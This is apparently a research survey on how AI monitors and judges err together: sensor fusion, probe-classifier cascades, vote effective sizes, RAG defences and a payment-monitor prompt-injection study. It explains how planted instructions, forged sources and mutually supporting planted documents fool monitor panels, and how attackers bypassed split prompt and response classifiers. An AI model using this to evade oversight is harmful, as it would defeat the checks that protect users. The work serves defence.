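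*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), which studied mirrors that create phantom objects in LiDAR data, proposes a monitor that looks for conflicts between sensors. It warns that a simple version could cause dangerous false alarms, since the sensors respond differently to weather and light. A car may brake in response to a false alarm. The paper also tested a thermal camera, which exposed the phantom in both scenarios tested. The camera recorded only the background temperature where the LiDAR placed an object, because a mirror that redirects laser pulses doesn't produce the heat of a real vehicle.

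An attacker who knows about such checks would try to supply matching evidence to every sensor. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated this by inserting a false car or pedestrian at the same place in both the camera image and the LiDAR data. The software accepted it in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5%). But the detector was PointPillars, which Hallyburton and colleagues class as a LiDAR-only system, so the result is weak evidence that the matching camera image made any difference. The attack has also not yet been tested with physical equipment.

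## What do AI monitors share, and how often do they err together?

Designers usually give AI monitors the same text, whereas a camera and a laser scanner measure the road separately. In the published designs that Zanolini reviewed, each monitor receives all of the agent's actions and tool outputs, and often its reasoning. Only one design gave different monitors different sources. Monitors that read the same text can still correct one another if they interpret it differently, so the value of a second monitor depends on how often it repeats the first one's mistakes.

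### How designers combine AI monitors

The counterpart of feature-level fusion among AI monitors is a single model that reads all the evidence and makes one decision. Anthropic moved towards this design in its safeguards against Claude models helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's response. Attackers got past it with responses that looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that reads the response together with the prompt, so it can catch a response whose meaning depends on the prompt.

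The finished system also uses score-level fusion. A probe, which is a small classifier that takes the internal activity of the monitored model as its input, checks every exchange. It costs very little to run, because the monitored model has already computed that activity while processing the text. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language-model classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

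$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The scores are log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, so a very confident error by one detector can outweigh a correct score from the other. In a month-long trial on ordinary traffic, the probe forwarded about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05%.

Cunningham and colleagues found that pairing a probe with a language-model classifier stopped more attacks and used less compute than pairing two language-model classifiers. They tested both pairs on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose job was to attack the safeguards. The probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores had with each other. Still, the probe and the classifiers learned from the same training examples, and another classifier of the same kind had produced the probe's labels. The team also chose each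 pair's weights on the test data, which probably makes both pairs look slightly better than they are.

Decision-level fusion of AI monitors can be a vote, as in Zanolini's experiments, or a cascade, in which a monitor that needs little compute handles the easy cases. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade from Google DeepMind that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. The cascade allows requests that a probe scores below a lower threshold and blocks those it scores above an upper one. A language model classifies the rest. When the language model classified about 8% of cases, the cascade made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

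This pairing works because the two detectors have different weaknesses. Probes trained on short texts often failed on long ones, and language models cope better with unfamiliar kinds of input. But in a cascade, unlike a vote, the language model checks only the requests the probe is unsure about. If the probe is confident that a harmful request is harmless, the request gets through, and this can also happen in Anthropic's system.

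### A judge that reads other judges' reasons

Some designs let monitors read one another's work before the final decision. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested one such design on 300 factual claims, each with a fixed packet of evidence. Two language models proposed quotations from the packet that supported or refuted the claim. A third model, the auditor, judged what each quotation established. A program then derived the verdict from the findings that the auditor and proposer agreed on.

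Pavlíček and colleagues hid from the auditor whether a proposer had offered a quotation as support or as refutation, because a judging model drifts towards a score placed in its context, even when instructed to disregard it. They also cite work in which models that discuss a question give up a correct answer for an incorrect consensus. When monitors read one another's conclusions, one monitor's error can therefore spread to the others, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

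Even with the conclusions hidden, the three models didn't contribute three independent opinions. The team tried six assignments of models to roles. Two systems with the same auditor agreed on 85% to 95% of the claims, whichever models proposed the quotations. When the proposers were the same and the auditors differed in size, agreement fell to 72% to 75%. To predict how such a system will err, a designer would therefore look mainly at the auditor, which judges last.

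### What a vote can and cannot repair

Monitors can share much more than the text in front of them:

| What the monitors share | How it makes them err together | Whether a vote can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Input text or source | Each monitor correctly reads the same false record | Only if monitors with another source can change the outcome |
| Retrieved data | Separate searches return the same false document | As above |
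| The agent's explanation | A planted instruction reaches every monitor | Only if enough monitors ignore it |
| Prompt | Each monitor applies the same badly worded rule | Rarely |
| Base model | Each monitor has the same weakness | Yes, if other models can outvote them |
| Training data | Models from different companies learn the same mistake | Only if enough monitors learned otherwise |

As with the forged invoice, voting can't correct the error when every monitor reads the same false record. The same problem arises when records look separate but come from a single upstream feed, which Zanolini counts as one source. The agent's explanation is easier to deal with, because a designer can withhold it from the monitors.

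A shared prompt can lead different models to make the same error, which can look like a coincidence. One claim in the fact-checking study named two men and said they had been jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The human fact-checkers had accepted the claim, and so did Alibaba's Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. But the prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, and two larger models, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen and Google's Gemma, both took this literally and answered that there was not enough information.

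Shared software can have the same effect. Another claim put tourism at 24% of Kenya's economy, while the evidence gave figures between 8.2% and 10.9%. Three models that judged the claim on their own all refuted it. In one of the multi-role systems, the auditor agreed that the evidence refuted the claim, but a rule in the program rejected the comparison because the claim gave no time period, so the system reached no verdict. The other five multi-role systems ran the same program and also reached no verdict.

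Shared training data is the hardest dependency to see from outside. A company may train its model on text that another company's model wrote. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work on the problem that arises when the model that wrote the text, or a related one, later grades the model trained on it. A probe is tied even more closely to the model it monitors, because it shares that model's input and internal representation. If the model misinterprets a request, the probe receives the misinterpretation and may be unable to correct it.

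### Measuring shared errors

To find out how often two monitors err together, an engineer can run both on cases with known answers. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of cases that each monitor gets wrong, and $p_{12}$ the share that both get wrong. The φ coefficient is then

$$\varphi = \frac{p_{12} - p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

The numerator measures how much more often both monitors err together than chance would predict. Suppose each monitor misjudges 100 of 1,000 cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10. If both are wrong on 55, φ is (0.055 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.5.

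Good monitors may make too few errors for this calculation. In Zanolini's first study, none of the twelve monitors approved any of the 20 plain frauds, and φ is undefined for a monitor that makes no errors. Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from harder tests, such as multiple-choice exams, or from judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. Both tasks differ somewhat from checking an agent's payments.

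Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest of these comparisons in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used two public collections of exam answers. Helm has answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, and a collection hosted by the company Hugging Face has answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. For the exams, they took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

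On Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched one time in three. On the Hugging Face data, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

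They then estimated what made two models agree on errors. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to the rate of agreement and a shared base architecture added 7.6. In their regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed about 5 points more often than an average pair. On Helm, the same difference in accuracy added about 13.5 points, and a shared developer added only 2.2. Buying monitors from different companies therefore removes only part of the correlation, and buying the most accurate ones may increase it.

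These baselines probably exaggerate how alike the models are. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two strangers who both answered wrong would also pick the same option more than one time in three. And if the answer key is wrong, every model that answers correctly counts as making the same mistake. Mistakes in the answer key don't matter for a vote, because the models voted for the right answer, but tempting options do, because a vote fails when its members agree on a wrong answer for any reason.

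### More capable models, more similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that accounts for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so raw agreement says little about their mistakes. The measure, called CAPA, is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

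Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models give the same answer if each samples its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected if the models were independent but just as accurate. For example, two independent models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 65% of answers (0.8² for the right option plus 0.2²/3 for the wrong ones). If the two actually agree on 80%, CAPA is about 0.42. Unlike φ, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

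Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. With the judged model's accuracy controlled for, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Kim and colleagues found a similar bias, which they attribute to judges marking a wrong answer as right when they would have given that answer themselves.

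The same bias can cause false acceptances when a monitor checks an agent. If both models share an error, the monitor will approve an action based on it, even without an attacker. Engineers should therefore measure how correlated a monitor's errors are with the agent's, as well as the correlation between monitors. *Who Judges Matters* reports that judges from all four model families it tested favoured answers from their own family.

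Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and models with an unusual architecture called Mamba weren't a clear exception. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the study can't show whether the trend continued in today's much stronger models.

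Monitors whose errors are more correlated can still make fewer joint errors. If two monitors are each wrong on 30% of cases and their errors have a correlation (φ) of 0.3, both are wrong on about 15% of cases. If two better monitors are each wrong on 5% of cases, with a φ of 0.6, both are wrong on only about 3%. The better pair is much safer, but its second monitor catches only 38% of the first one's errors, compared with 49% in the weaker pair.

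### How many opinions a panel contains

The effective panel size turns these correlations into a number of independent monitors. If $n$ independent scores each have variance $\sigma^2$, their average has variance $\sigma^2/n$. If every pair of scores has correlation $r$, the variance of the average is larger, at $\sigma^2[1+(n-1)r]/n$. An average of $m$ independent scores would be equally noisy when

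$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Twelve monitors with a mean correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 12/6.5, or about 1.8. Adding more helps very little, because $m$ can never exceed $1/r$:

| Monitors | Mean correlation 0.1 | Mean correlation 0.39 | Mean correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

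The middle column uses a value measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced. The mean φ between the models' errors on 1,000 sentence pairs was 0.391, which gives an effective panel size of 2.18.

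A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have scored about 94%. On three other sets of tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. The panel still did better than its average member, which scored about 67.5%. It can therefore help a designer who doesn't know which judge is best, since finding out requires cases with known answers.

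The nine judges were also wrong on 9.1% of the 319 pairs where they all gave the same answer. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%. A designer who sends only disputed cases to a person would miss all of these errors.

Most of the obvious remedies failed. Rewording the prompt for all the judges changed the effective size by at most 0.03, and asking them to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. Weighting the judges by accuracy raised the panel's score by only 0.2 points. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges with an effective size of 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard cases. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, and pairs from the same company were only slightly more alike than other pairs.

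Ambiguity in the sentences doesn't explain the result. Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people, so a judge who sides with the minority on an ambiguous sentence hasn't clearly made a mistake. But the effective size was only 2.67 even on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on questions with definite answers. Panels of people, simulated by drawing ten answers for each pair, had an effective size of 4.0 to 5.8, roughly twice that of the models.

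### What the average correlation hides

Two panels with the same effective size can fail in very different ways. For example, twelve monitors might form three groups of four, where each group reads its own source, members of a group always err together, and different groups err independently. Of the 66 pairs of monitors, 18 have a correlation of 1 and the rest have a correlation of 0, so the mean is 0.27 and the effective size is exactly 3. A panel in which every pair had a correlation of 0.27 would also have an effective size of 3. In the grouped panel, however, one forged source would mislead a known group of four, and the average correlation doesn't reveal this.

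Asking one model several times adds the least. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts from Qwen3 models, which makes five votes equivalent to about 1.03 independent votes. For MiniMax, another model, the correlations were 0.66 to 0.71, and five votes were equivalent to about 1.3. The smallest Qwen3 model picked the better of two answers 46.3% of the time with one vote and only 48.2% with five. This small gain is weak evidence that correlation limits voting, because even independent votes don't help a judge that is right less than half the time.

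Pavlíček and colleagues got slightly more from repetition by changing the order of the evidence each time. A majority vote of five readings by the small Qwen model was right on 196 of 300 claims, compared with 186 for a single reading. Their comparison of different models is another reason not to choose monitors by brand. Error consistency, which has the same form as CAPA but records only whether each model is right or wrong, was 0.78 between the larger Qwen model and Gemma, but only 0.52 between the two Qwen models. Much of the similarity probably comes from caution, since both larger models often declined to decide, as they did in the bacon case.

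Even a detector that isn't a language model may not err independently of language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language-model judges with a decision model called Jev. In 82 of the 83 cases the study examined where Jev was confident and wrong, the median score of three language-model judges was the same wrong answer. Some of these may be mistakes in the answer key, which would make every good judge look wrong at once, and confident errors aren't typical of all errors. But the study found no panel of judges, with or without Jev, that clearly beat the best single judge. A different kind of detector is worth adding only if tests show that it errs on different cases.

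### Programs written independently

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In the 1970s, some proposed having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each result. They assumed the teams would make mistakes independently. The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, then ran the programs on a million random test cases.

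The 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. Students at different universities made some of the same mistakes. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Supporters of the method criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed it.

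*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Models from several companies produced 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on the same test in 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard. Every programmer worked from that specification, so it had the same effect as a shared prompt.

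Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 tests and a majority vote of three failed on 131. About two thirds of the possible trios never failed. If errors had been independent, the average trio would have failed less than once in a million tests, so correlation removed much of the possible benefit but far from all of it. As with Kohli's panel, the vote beat the average member, but it might not beat the best one. The test cases were also random, whereas someone who knew which part of the specification most of the programs had misread could choose inputs on which they fail together every time.

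## Is one language model that reads everything easier to mislead than several that each read a part?

The 48 AI-written programs in the last experiment all followed one specification, so a confusing line in it could affect every vote. Giving each voter different material to read reduces the input they share. The best evidence on whether that helps comes from experiments in which language models answer questions from documents, with false documents planted among the genuine ones. Researchers have given the same model the same documents all at once and one at a time.

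In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program called the retriever finds passages that seem relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from them. The standard design puts all the passages into one prompt, which resembles feature-level fusion. The isolated design has the model read each passage in a separate run and uses a program to combine the answers, which resembles decision-level fusion. A planted passage can then affect only the run that includes it, even if all the runs use the same model with the same weaknesses.

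In the standard design, even one false passage often misleads the model. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) altered passages that a small Llama model used to check factual claims. In a control with no altered passages, 0.4% of answers were scored as fooled. The share rose to 35.7% with one altered passage, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three.

### Combining the separate answers

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced RobustRAG, an isolated design that several later papers use as a baseline, in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. For each question, they took ten passages from Google Search. The model responded to each passage separately, and replies of "I don't know" were not counted in the vote.

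A majority vote works for multiple-choice questions, but free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, such as "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". Xiang and colleagues tried two ways to solve this problem.

In the first, a program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It keeps a keyword that appears in at least three answers, or in a fifth of them if that is fewer. The model then answers the question again from the remaining keywords, without the passages. Each answer can add only one to a keyword's count, so a planted passage gains nothing by repeating "Fuji" fifty times. But the threshold drops when many passages produce no answer. If only five produce one, the threshold is a single answer, so a keyword from one planted passage is kept.

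The second method builds one answer, one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). Each run gives a probability for every possible next token. The program adds up each token's probabilities across the runs and picks the token with the highest total. A planted passage can add at most 1 to any total, so its influence is bounded, like that of the forged score in the adding lock.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 100 questions about recent news. In the middle columns, one of the ten passages was planted and contained either an instruction or a false statement. The last column gives the share of questions whose answer provably stays correct no matter what one planted passage contains.

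| Model and design | No attack | Planted instruction | Planted falsehood | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, all passages together | 69% | 5% | 16% | none |
| Mistral, keywords | 71% | 72% | 72% | 38% |
| Mistral, token by token | 62% | 57% | 56% | 37% |
| Llama 2, all passages together | 61% | 1% | 9% | none |
| Llama 2, keywords | 64% | 64% | 64% | 34% |
| Llama 2, token by token | 61% | 59% | 60% | 31% |

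One planted passage nearly ruined the standard design but barely affected the isolated ones, although these still gave the attacker's answer to 3% to 15% of the questions. Isolation reduced accuracy only slightly here, and the isolated runs took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long. The guaranteed figures are much lower than the measured ones because they also cover attacks that nobody has tried.

Both models are small and date from 2023, so the standard design may collapse less severely with current models. But greater capability doesn't obviously protect a model. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o accepted planted claims more often than two other models when it read everything together, and suggests that this is because it follows instructions in the text more faithfully.

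### The vote-margin guarantee

The guarantee is easiest to derive for a plain vote. Suppose each passage casts one vote and an attacker rewrites $k$ of the passages. (Here $k$ counts corrupted passages, whereas in a k-of-n rule it counts the votes required.) At most $k$ votes change, because each passage affects only its own run. The worst a changed vote can do is move from the winner to a rival, which narrows the lead by 2. If the winner had $v_1$ votes and the runner-up $v_2$, the lead after the attack is at least

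$$v_1 - v_2 - 2k$$

The winner therefore does not change if it led by more than $2k$ votes, even if the attacker knows the model, the question and the voting rule.

If seven of ten passages give Everest as the highest mountain, two give K2 and one gives Fuji, Everest leads by 5 votes. If an attacker rewrites two Everest passages to support K2, Everest still wins 5 to 4, but if the attacker rewrites three, K2 wins 5 to 4. When all ten passages agree, their answer still wins if four are corrupted and ties if five are. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, guaranteed accuracy also fell to zero when half of the ten passages were corrupt.

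RobustRAG's own rule is slightly different because it assumes an attacker can add passages but can't rewrite existing ones. The $k$ new passages push the $k$ lowest-ranked ones out of the top ten. The designer counts the votes of the genuine passages that remain, and the winner is safe if it leads by more than $k$, since the new passages can add at most $k$ votes to a rival and can't take any more from the winner. If two planted passages push out two that supported Everest, the remaining votes are 5, 2 and 1. Everest leads by 3, which is more than 2, and wins by 5 to 4 at worst. On multiple-choice questions, where RobustRAG uses a plain vote, Mistral answered 81% correctly without an attack, and 71% were guaranteed to be answered correctly despite one added passage.

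Passages without a vote make the margin thinner. If only three of the ten contain an answer and all three agree, the result survives one rewritten passage but not two. The guarantee also protects whatever answer was winning, so it protects a wrong answer just as well as a right one. (Xiang and colleagues count only the right ones.)

A designer can let each run read a few passages together, but this leaves fewer votes. Ten passages in groups of three make four groups, and a unanimous vote of four can withstand only one corrupted group. But groups of three raised Mistral's token-by-token accuracy to that of the standard design when there was no attack.

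### Copies, publishers and retrievers

The arithmetic is sound for any $k$, but the designer has to know how large $k$ can be. Isolating the runs from one another doesn't make the passages they read independent. If the seven Everest passages all reprint one news agency's report, anyone who can alter that report controls seven votes. A publisher that operates seven of the websites has the same control.

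An attacker who can steer the retriever doesn't need to change any existing page. Six planted pages among the top ten win a plain vote outright. Xiang and colleagues trust the search engine, so they assume that few planted pages will rank that high, and they don't defend the search step.

Tests suggest that language models often fail to discount copied passages, even though a model that reads everything together could detect that seven passages are copies. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models sets of documents that all opposed their initial answer to a contested yes-or-no question. Paraphrases of one document changed the answer in 70% to 77% of cases, compared with 63% to 68% for different documents. When different documents did change the answer, it took fewer of them. The documents came without web addresses or dates, so the models had only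 the text to use.

Repetition can mislead a model even when the sources are named. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that repeating a claim from low-credibility sources could reverse a model's preference for a more credible source, though extra training reduced this bias by up to 79%. The evidence on exact copies is mixed. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites one study in which copies were as persuasive as several real sources and another in which a duplicate left accuracy unchanged.

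It is also hard to find out afterwards which passage misled a model that read them all. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document had influenced its answer most, then removed the documents one at a time to check. The model was right for only 26% of the questions. With isolated runs, the designer can look up which passages produced the false answer.

### What isolation loses

Suppose one document names a company's auditor, and another reports that this person is married to the company's treasurer. Together they show that the auditor isn't independent. A model that reads only one of them can only answer "I don't know", and an isolated design discards both answers.

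*MH-RAG-DIVE* (2026) notes that passages that look irrelevant on their own can become essential in combination. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage could answer. Yu and colleagues' system also processes documents separately at first. Without an attack, it answered 50% to 79% of the questions in four ordinary datasets, but only 40% in HotpotQA, whose questions need several documents.

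Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones and voting on each. *DeFT-RAG* (2026) also splits questions, though for accuracy rather than security. One of its examples requires passages about the musician Kevin Drew and about Toronto, neither of which the question mentions. On a set of questions that need three linked facts, standard retrieval found all the necessary passages only 7% of the time, so isolation doesn't explain every failure. But splitting creates a new weakness, because each vote needs its own safe margin, and a false answer to the first question misdirects the search for the second.

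Long answers also scored lower with the keyword and token-by-token methods when there was no attack. When Mistral wrote short biographies from ten passages, the standard design scored 78.4 out of 100, the keyword method 64.8, and the better of two token-by-token settings 71.2.

A vote can also discard correct answers. If a question asks when Michael Jordan was born, 1963 is right for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, but a vote keeps only one. Honest sources may also disagree, as Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026) found in transplant centres' patient handbooks in *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*. When genuine sources are split, the leading answer's margin may be too small to support any guarantee, even before an attack.

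Isolated runs can keep much of the benefit of pooling if they report facts instead of verdicts. For example, one run might read an invoice while another reads the vendor record, which lists a different account number. The runs will miss the mismatch if they report only verdicts, but if each reports the number it found, a simple program can compare them.

### Designs that compare before they combine

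*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses isolated runs to choose passages, then lets the model read the chosen ones together. A second model checks every pair of isolated answers for a contradiction. A program then finds the largest set of passages whose answers are all compatible, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked passages. If three passages support Everest and two support Fuji, the model writes its final answer from the three that support Everest.

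The table compares this design with the two earlier ones when GPT-4o-mini reads ten passages, one of which may contain a planted instruction. The question columns give the percentage of questions answered correctly, and the biography columns give a score out of 100.

| Design | Questions, no attack | Planted first | Planted last | Biographies, no attack | Planted first | Planted last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
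| All passages together | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

Without an attack, ReliabilityRAG is almost as accurate as the standard design, and it keeps the detail that RobustRAG loses in biographies. But it doesn't help with the auditor, because it discards passages that produce no answer before it looks for contradictions. It also needs a majority of the passages to be compatible with each other. With a perfect contradiction check and fewer than half of the passages corrupt, it would keep exactly the genuine ones. When honest sources disagree, however, it tends to favour the highest-ranked view.

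For larger collections, Shen and colleagues sample small groups from 50 passages, with high-ranked passages more likely to be chosen. In one test, a planted passage reached the final set for 0.8% of questions when it was ranked last and 61.4% when it was ranked first. This weighting helps if a high rank is hard to obtain. Otherwise an attacker can target the high ranks, just as unequal weights let an attacker target the most heavily weighted sensors. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) describes RA-RAG, which estimates each source's reliability instead of relying on rank.

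*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares small sets of passages by converting each set into numbers that represent its meaning, then chooses a set close to most of the others. This requires more than half of the possible sets to be free of planted passages. Ten passages make 45 pairs. Two planted passages leave 28 clean pairs, which is enough, but three leave only 21. A plain vote among the ten passages would survive four planted ones if the clean passages all agreed, so even combining passages in pairs reduces the number of planted ones a design can tolerate. With a fifth of the passages corrupt, the system answered 71% of one dataset's questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 1%. Its mathematical guarantee limits how far the chosen text can shift in meaning, which is weaker than guaranteeing that the final answer stays the same.

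Other designs let the separate runs influence one another. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) gave each document to a separate copy of a model. The copies could revise their answers over up to three rounds, after reading a summary of the previous round. On questions with conflicting documents but one right answer, switching from a single prompt containing everything to this design raised accuracy from 27.3% to 43.1% for a Llama model and from 38.5% to 57.7% for a Qwen model. But the vote-margin guarantee no longer applies after the first round, because the summary can carry a planted claim to every copy. Yu and colleagues tested a different debate system and found that planted documents written to support one another misled it two to three times as often as ordinary ones.

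Yu and colleagues' own system, Cordon-MAS, keeps the original documents away from the model that writes the answer. One model turns each document into short factual claims, a second component checks whether claims from different documents agree, and the final model receives only the claims that pass. Across five datasets, the system endorsed the attacker's claim for 2.1% of questions, compared with 14.3% for RobustRAG and 27.5% for the standard design. The comparison may be unfair to RobustRAG, since the published examples suggest it had only two groups of passages, so a single corrupt group would leave no uncorrupted majority. The 2.1% figure also seems fragile, because on one dataset the rate was 2.0% in one sample of questions and 26.5% in another.

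The rate is low partly because Cordon-MAS often declines to answer. Without an attack, it declined 40% of the questions and correctly answered about 49% of the total, slightly fewer than the standard design's 53%. When several planted documents supported one another, their claims got through the whole system 63.3% of the time. Checking documents against each other fails when an attacker has made them agree, just as comparing camera and LiDAR data does.

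Telling one model to look for contradictions takes less compute but is a weaker defence. On two of the datasets, that instruction reduced endorsements of planted claims from 34% to 24%. Yu and colleagues found that the model could still endorse the false claim after its written reasoning had identified a contradiction.

### From answering questions to monitoring

Mistakes the attacker didn't cause matter more for monitors than they do in these experiments. When a question has many possible answers, runs that misread a genuine passage will often give different wrong answers, and few of these will match the attacker's. A monitor can only approve or block, so every mistaken approval of a bad action helps the attacker. If two of nine monitors would wrongly approve an action anyway, an attacker needs to mislead only three more to win a majority.

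Few studies seem to compare these two kinds of monitoring directly. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested how well models find the important decisions in long records of an agent's work, and the evidence for those decisions. Finding more of the right evidence sometimes went with a worse interpretation of the decision, so giving a monitor the relevant part of a record may not be enough for it to interpret the decision correctly. However, the study didn't compare one monitor that reads everything with several that each read a part.

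The closest practical comparison is Anthropic's move from separate prompt and response classifiers to one that reads both. It favours joint reading, because attackers had exploited the fact that neither classifier saw both the prompt and the response. Separate reading protects against a different attack, in which text misleads any model that reads it.

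## Which AI monitors are fooled together when their inputs are manipulated?

Text that misleads any model that reads it does the most damage when many monitors read the same text. To measure this, Zanolini recorded which of the payment monitors gave wrong verdicts together under each attack. Attacks that tried to get a fraud approved misled very different groups of monitors from attacks that tried to get a correct payment blocked.

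### Twelve monitors and three sources

In the test, a user asks an AI agent to pay a vendor. The agent proposes a payment, with a recipient, account number, amount, currency and reference, and attaches a short justification. The user's request names the vendor but not the account or the amount, so a monitor must check these against a source. The three sources are an invoice e-mail, the vendor record in the company's accounting system, and the vendor's web portal. Any one of them is enough if it is genuine. A payment is good only if its recipient, account, amount and reference are all correct, so every verdict is clearly right or wrong.

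The monitors ran on four small models that anyone can download: Meta's Llama 3.1, Mistral's Ministral 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Google's Gemma 4. Zanolini ran each model separately on each source, which made twelve monitors. All twelve also read the user's request, the proposed payment and the agent's justification.

A note in the justification therefore reaches all twelve monitors, and false information in a source reaches four. In a source, the attacker can replace the account number or the amount, or add a notice, such as a claim that the vendor has changed accounts. Some attacks manipulated both the justification and a source.

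For a single payment, the fooled set contains every monitor that gave the wrong verdict. But these models generate text partly at random, so the same attack may mislead a monitor on one payment and not on the next. Zanolini therefore repeated each attack on 20 payments, or 40 in a second study, and put a monitor in the attack's fooled set if it was wrong on at least half of them. If a note misleads one monitor on 17 of 20 payments, another on 12 and a third on 3, only the first two are in the set.

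A list of the sets of monitors that are fooled together contains information that pairwise correlations lack. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise correlations cannot identify the cases in which every judge is wrong. Suppose two monitors each err half the time, independently of each other. If a third errs exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, all three err together in a quarter of cases. If it instead errs exactly when only one of the first two is wrong, the three never err together. The correlation (φ) between every pair of monitors is 0 in both examples.

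### Why the pilot led to a second study

Zanolini pre-registered the pilot's hypotheses and success criteria before running any attack. The pilot covered 54 attacks, each tried in both directions, and produced 30,888 verdicts. It pooled the sets of monitors that each attack fooled into one list, and two of those sets together contained all twelve monitors. This seemed to rule out any reliable approval rule, because if one attack can mislead a group of monitors and another can mislead all the rest, you can't tell from a split verdict which side to trust. Under the pre-registered criteria, this result stopped the planned larger study.

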